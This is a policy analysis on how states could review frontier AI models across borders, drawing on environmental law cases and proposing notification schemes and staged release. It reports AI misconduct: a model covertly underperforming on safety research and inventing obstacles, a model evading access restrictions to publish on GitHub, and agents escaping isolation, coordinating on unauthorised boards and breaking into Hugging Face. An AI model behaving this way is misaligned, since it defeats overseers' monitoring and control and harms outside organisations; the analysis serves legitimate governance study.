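OpenAI found a change in GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that a family review would probably have missed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the task was described as research to improve AI capabilities, but about 10% when it was described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

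The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says its main concern was the concealment, because an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. This matters to other states because safety research produces the safeguards their citizens rely on. If a model secretly does that research badly, the developer may overestimate how well it can control later models.

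None of the five limits measures this behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, so Astra could have developed it even with the same base weights as an earlier model that lacked it. In a capability test, the poor results would look like a lack of ability. Under a rule that exempts models with equal or lower scores, a model that hid its abilities during testing could appear safer than its predecessor. The EU code counts deliberate underperformance in a test as deception and requires developers to use methods that reduce the risk of it. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's behaviour, and the company did not find its exact cause.

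A review could have found the gap by giving the model the same tasks with different stated purposes. Evaluators would need about 490 independent items for each purpose to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual significance level, which is manageable with automated tests. Choosing which comparison to make is harder, because a model might treat some other subject or user differently and nobody can test every possibility.

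The EU's condition that the developer "knows of" no relevant difference would not have helped before anyone noticed the gap. The code's rules on updating reports would be more useful after the discovery. A family review with the same rules would reopen for GPT-6 Astra and require a check of GPT-6.2 Astra, because models in the same family can share a fault. But they can also differ. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the version between those two, because of its deception. Each model's behaviour therefore needs a fresh test, even when the rest of the review can carry over.

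### An example of a family notification

The table outlines a notice that a state of origin might send to affected states. No government has proposed one in this form, and the figures are only examples.

| Subject | What the notice declares | What reopens the review |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | One base model, identified by its hash, and all versions trained from it in the next six months | A new base model, training compute more than 30 per cent above the assessed version, or the end of the six months |
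| Abilities | Test results for the least protected version in cyberattacks, biology and AI research | A version completes a listed dangerous task that no assessed version could complete, or does so at less than half the cost |
| Behaviour | Rates of deception and covert underperformance in matched tests | A clear worsening, or a serious incident or near miss involving any member |
| Safeguards | The share of attacks blocked in a standard test | A lower share, or a newly discovered way around the safeguards |
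| Access and use | Public access with full safeguards, fewer safeguards for approved organisations, and internal research use | A new group of users, control of critical infrastructure, or publication of the weights |
| Planned changes | The developer's plans for further training and new safeguards | A material change outside the plan |

The section on planned changes would require little extra work from developers that follow the EU code, because they already have to report how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how future versions may differ.

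Suppose the state of origin sends this notice in March and delays approval while it consults the affected states. One of them asks that the companies maintaining its hospital software get early access, and the developer agrees. In May, the developer finishes a cheaper version. Resident evaluators confirm within a few days that it is within every limit, and the developer releases it without another standstill.

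In July, a new version breaks into a simulated hospital network that every earlier member of the family had failed to break into. The state of origin must stop the new version's release, send the results to the affected states and consult them again. The consultation can focus on cyberattacks if the tests for biology and the other risks show no change. The developer may keep selling the March and May versions in the meantime.

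The evaluators then repeat the July test on the May version with the same improved tools, and the May version succeeds too. It has been in public use for two months, so a standstill can no longer prevent its release. The state of origin would have to decide whether to restrict it, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it.

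## Review after deployment as a substitute

Post-deployment review consists of monitoring a model in use, reporting incidents and reassessing the risk. It can supplement a prior assessment by checking its predictions, or it can replace one, in which case the developer releases the model without waiting and other states learn of problems as they appear. International law requires monitoring as a supplement, but in 2015 the International Court of Justice refused to accept later studies as a substitute. For AI, the substitute works only if someone can detect the harm, stop it in time, undo it and trace it to a model. Some of the most worrying harms don't meet these conditions. A possible middle course is to release a model in stages, with a review before each widening of access.

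### Monitoring duties in environmental law

In its guide to the Espoo Convention, UNECE describes post-project analysis as an optional study of the activity "as implemented" and its observed impact. Under article 7, either state can ask for such an analysis, and the two then decide together whether to carry it out. If the analysis gives either state reasonable grounds to conclude that there is significant cross-border harm, that state must inform the other immediately, and they consult on how to reduce the harm. Another aim is to check past predictions so that states can assess similar projects better. Such checks would be particularly useful for AI because a similar model usually follows within weeks.

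General international law is stricter than the Espoo Convention, which does not always require a formal analysis after a project begins. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that a state must monitor a project's effects, if necessary for as long as the project lasts. But the court also required an assessment before the project began.

### The road along the San Juan River

In late 2010, Costa Rica began building a road near its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects. The road is nearly 160 km long and follows the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for 108 km. About half of that stretch is within 100 metres of the water. Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river. The ICJ found in *Certain Activities and Construction of a Road (Judgment)* (2015) that the project carried a risk of significant cross-border harm and that Costa Rica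 should have assessed it before starting work.

Costa Rica argued that an emergency had excused it. Nicaragua had occupied Isla Portillos, a disputed area, and Costa Rica said it needed the road to reach police posts and remote communities and to evacuate people if fighting broke out.

The Court rejected this argument on the facts. Construction was going to take several years, and the territorial dispute was already before the Court when work began. The road reached only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate, and Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting there. It also declared the emergency in February 2011, after work had started. An exemption in Costa Rica's own law made no difference, because national law can determine what an assessment contains but not whether international law requires one. The Court left open whether a real emergency could excuse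 a state from doing an assessment.

If a state of origin released a frontier model without assessment because a rival was ahead, it would probably lose its case for similar reasons. A race that lasts for years leaves time for at least a short assessment.

Costa Rica also relied on later studies: a management plan in April 2012, a diagnostic assessment in November 2013 and a follow-up in January 2015. The ICJ held that these did not meet the duty because they examined the effects of stretches Costa Rica had already built and did not evaluate the risk of future harm. A prior assessment is meant to influence how a state designs and carries out a project, but the diagnostic assessment came about three years into construction. By analogy, a report on a released model could not replace the assessment its developer had skipped. Costa Rica remained obliged to assess any further risky work on the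 road, and the report could likewise still inform the assessment of the developer's next model.

The judges did not examine whether Costa Rica should have notified and consulted Nicaragua, because Costa Rica had never carried out the assessment that must come first. A state that reviews its projects only afterwards may therefore never become obliged to warn anyone.

Nicaragua also failed to prove that the road had significantly harmed the river. Its experts estimated that the road added 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment to the river each year, while Costa Rica put the figure at about 75,000. Even the highest estimate was only about 2% of the river's total load, which varies greatly from natural causes. Nicaragua said sampling would not have helped because nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road was built. Costa Rica replied that Nicaragua could have compared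 the water upstream and downstream of the works. According to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), Costa Rica breached no substantive environmental obligation.

A good prior assessment would have recorded the state of the river before work began. Without that baseline, the affected state had to argue from estimates. Its experts also could not measure the erosion directly, because the road was across the border.

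### The case for reviewing afterwards

Review after deployment suits software better than roads. Tests cannot reproduce everything people will do with a model, so some failures appear only in use. A developer can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June, whereas a government cannot easily remove a road.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence for both points. It describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results on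 GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's actions over a whole series and can interrupt them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

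This is OpenAI's own account, and the company acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. The account also supports later review mainly as a supplement to testing before deployment, which OpenAI calls essential and wants developers to combine with close monitoring and the ability to pause. Monitoring worked here because few people had access and OpenAI controlled the model. It would have offered much less protection if the model had been released worldwide on the first day.

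Even under these conditions, OpenAI could not stop the method from spreading. It quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other participants in a public programming contest had already seen the method. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This method was harmless, but a new way to attack software could spread just as quickly.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

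Governments can learn of an incident much faster than they can complete a transboundary assessment. The table compares three sets of rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York deadline, which applies from 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
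| New York | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's approach makes the most sense for cross-border harm because the deadline depends on how quickly the damage could spread. Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report that a model is attacking power grids. The International Law Commission's articles require the state of origin to notify affected states of an emergency "without delay", though they don't set a number of days.

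These periods start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a short deadline does not help if nobody notices the harm. California partly addresses this by also asking for periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Department of Technology directs developers to send these summaries and their incident reports to a state cybersecurity centre. But neither state's rules give a foreign government a right to see the reports. The EU receives its own reports from developers, but most affected countries have no such arrangement.

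An incident in mid-June 2026 illustrates the gap. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes researchers who found that AI agents had used an obscure German wiki to exchange answers and techniques for getting around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such events. The damage seems to have been slight, but an American company's agents had used a German website without permission, and it was up to the company how soon Germany was told.

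### The channel between the United States and China

The closest equivalent to incident reporting between states is a channel for AI-related incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after a summit in Washington, both governments confirmed they would set up the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November.

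Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly if its own models were involved in a serious incident. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

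A quick warning could still be very valuable. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might otherwise think the US government had attacked deliberately. But the channel connects the two countries that host most of the leading developers and leaves out nearly all the other states their models could harm. It would not have carried a warning to Germany about the wiki. It also covers only incidents, so it gives neither government a right to comment on a model before release.

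### When later review is enough

Review after deployment can replace assessment before release only where it would still prevent most of the harm. Someone has to notice the problem in time to stop it, the damage has to be reversible, and investigators have to know which model caused it so they can restrict the right one.

Many ordinary faults meet these conditions. Suppose a model on the developer's servers starts giving wrong customs advice in Portuguese. Users complain, the developer uses its records to find the fault and corrects it, and the people affected get their money back. Delaying the release for a consultation between governments would achieve little in such a case.

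Gradual misuse is much harder to detect. Suppose criminals use a new model to write more convincing messages, and the frauds recorded in a country rise from about 10,000 a month to 10,200. If the monthly total has a standard deviation of 500, officials would need about 50 months of data before the release and 50 after it to be reasonably sure that fraud had risen. By then there would be 10,000 extra victims, and a developer that released a model every 49 days would have released about 30 more. The increase is 2%, the same share as the highest estimate of sediment from Costa Rica's road, and would be just as hard to distinguish from normal variation.

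The developer could detect some of this misuse sooner from its own records of requests, but it doesn't see the victims. The police do, but they seldom know which model the criminals used, and criminals may switch between models. For this kind of harm, investigators in different countries would have to share evidence about individual cases, because the harm would show up in national statistics far too late.

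Developers cannot withdraw published weights. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no records of its use and cannot add safeguards. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Such a switch would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. Assessment before release is therefore the last chance to prevent the publication of dangerous weights. A later review can only help people repair vulnerable systems and inform decisions about the next model.

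However, reviewing closed models in use can give warning of what models with downloadable weights will soon be able to do. According to the Center for AI Safety, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best downloadable models trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. If a closed model proved good at attacking hospital software, governments might have a few months to repair the software before anyone could download a similar model.

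### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened before any post-deployment review could have begun. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been isolated reached the internet, communicated through an unauthorised message board and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The model mainly responsible was for internal research only.

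Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on the message board.

Signs of trouble had appeared weeks earlier. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders responsible did not know the message board existed. OpenAI fixed the immediate problem and resumed the tests, and the agents began attacking Hugging Face around 10 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

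If OpenAI had been required to report what it found on 5 July, the length of the deadline would have mattered. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, about two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The EU's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, and California's fifteen-day deadline on 20 July, when OpenAI had already made the connection. Even an early report might have achieved little, because OpenAI had not yet understood what was happening.

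It is also doubtful that the July rules would have required one. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking ability falls within that exception.

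OpenAI could undo part of the damage. It isolated the model's weights, and it says the events did not affect its customers' data. But the agents had obtained a limited amount of private data, and some had copied private test material into a public dataset. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of such material. OpenAI could trace the attack because it had records of its agents' actions, which an affected state would not have had.

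Other developers had missed similar events. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic examined its models after the break-in and found that several had previously broken into companies from supposedly sealed environments, and that Meta made a similar discovery. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that agents in its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations. Governments that want to test dangerous models themselves would therefore also have to contain them.

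A standstill before public release would not have prevented the break-in either, since OpenAI did not intend to release the model. A treaty would have to apply to internal testing to cover such events, either through rules on how developers isolate their models or through resident evaluators who can observe the tests.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step. Before each step, the developer reviews how people used the model in the last stage and considers the risks of the next one. UNECE says that widening a motorway near a border would normally count as a major change under the Espoo Convention and so require a new assessment. An AI treaty could treat each significant widening of access to a model in the same way.

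The early stages of a release can provide far more evidence than testing alone. If 1,000 people give a model 20 tasks a day for two weeks, it completes 280,000 tasks. If it has no serious failures, reviewers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 93,000. But if the public then gave it 100 million tasks a day, there could still be more than 1,000 serious failures daily at that rate. Expanding to another limited group first would be safer.

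This calculation assumes that monitoring catches every failure and that the first users resemble later ones. Approved partners are unlikely to behave like criminals, so a trouble-free partner stage is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. Evaluators would still have to try to misuse the model themselves before public release.

The table shows how the stages might work between states. No government has proposed this arrangement.

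| Stage | Review before moving on | Role of affected states |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in isolation | What the model can do, and whether it stayed isolated | Receive notice of the tests and immediate word of any escape |
| Limited internal use | Failures that the tests missed, and how the developer fixed them | Receive a summary and ask questions |
| Approved partners in several countries | Incidents, attempted misuse and progress in repairing vulnerable software | Nominate partners and comment before public release |
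| Public access through the developer's servers | Monitoring continues, with a new review if access or tools change | Report harm and ask for restrictions |
| Publication of the weights, if planned | Full assessment and consultation beforehand | Comment while the developer can still decide against publication |

If each of the first three stages lasted two weeks, the model would reach the public after six weeks, slightly less than the typical time between one developer's releases. A serious failure would extend the stage in which it occurred, as happened when OpenAI paused its long-running model.

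The state of origin would need legal power to keep a model at its current stage of release. Otherwise, a developer could move to the next stage as soon as its customers were ready, and comments from abroad would arrive too late. The rules should also keep access at its present level by default until the review is complete, because pressure to expand will grow once partners depend on the model. A treaty could limit how long each requested delay lasts.

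Before each expansion of access, affected states would need notice and the monitoring results from the previous stage, including incidents in other countries. Some early partners would also need to be in those states. If every partner were American, the review would show little about how the model worked in other languages or with the software that foreign hospitals use. Each government would need a contact point that could receive a warning at any hour, pass it to the organisations at risk and ask the developer to restrict access.

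Smaller countries could share a contact point and technical staff with their neighbours, but each would have to collect its own figures on fraud, network intrusions and hospital breakdowns before its first users got access to the model. A government that started counting only after the release would struggle to show what had changed, just as Nicaragua could not show what the river had been like before the road.
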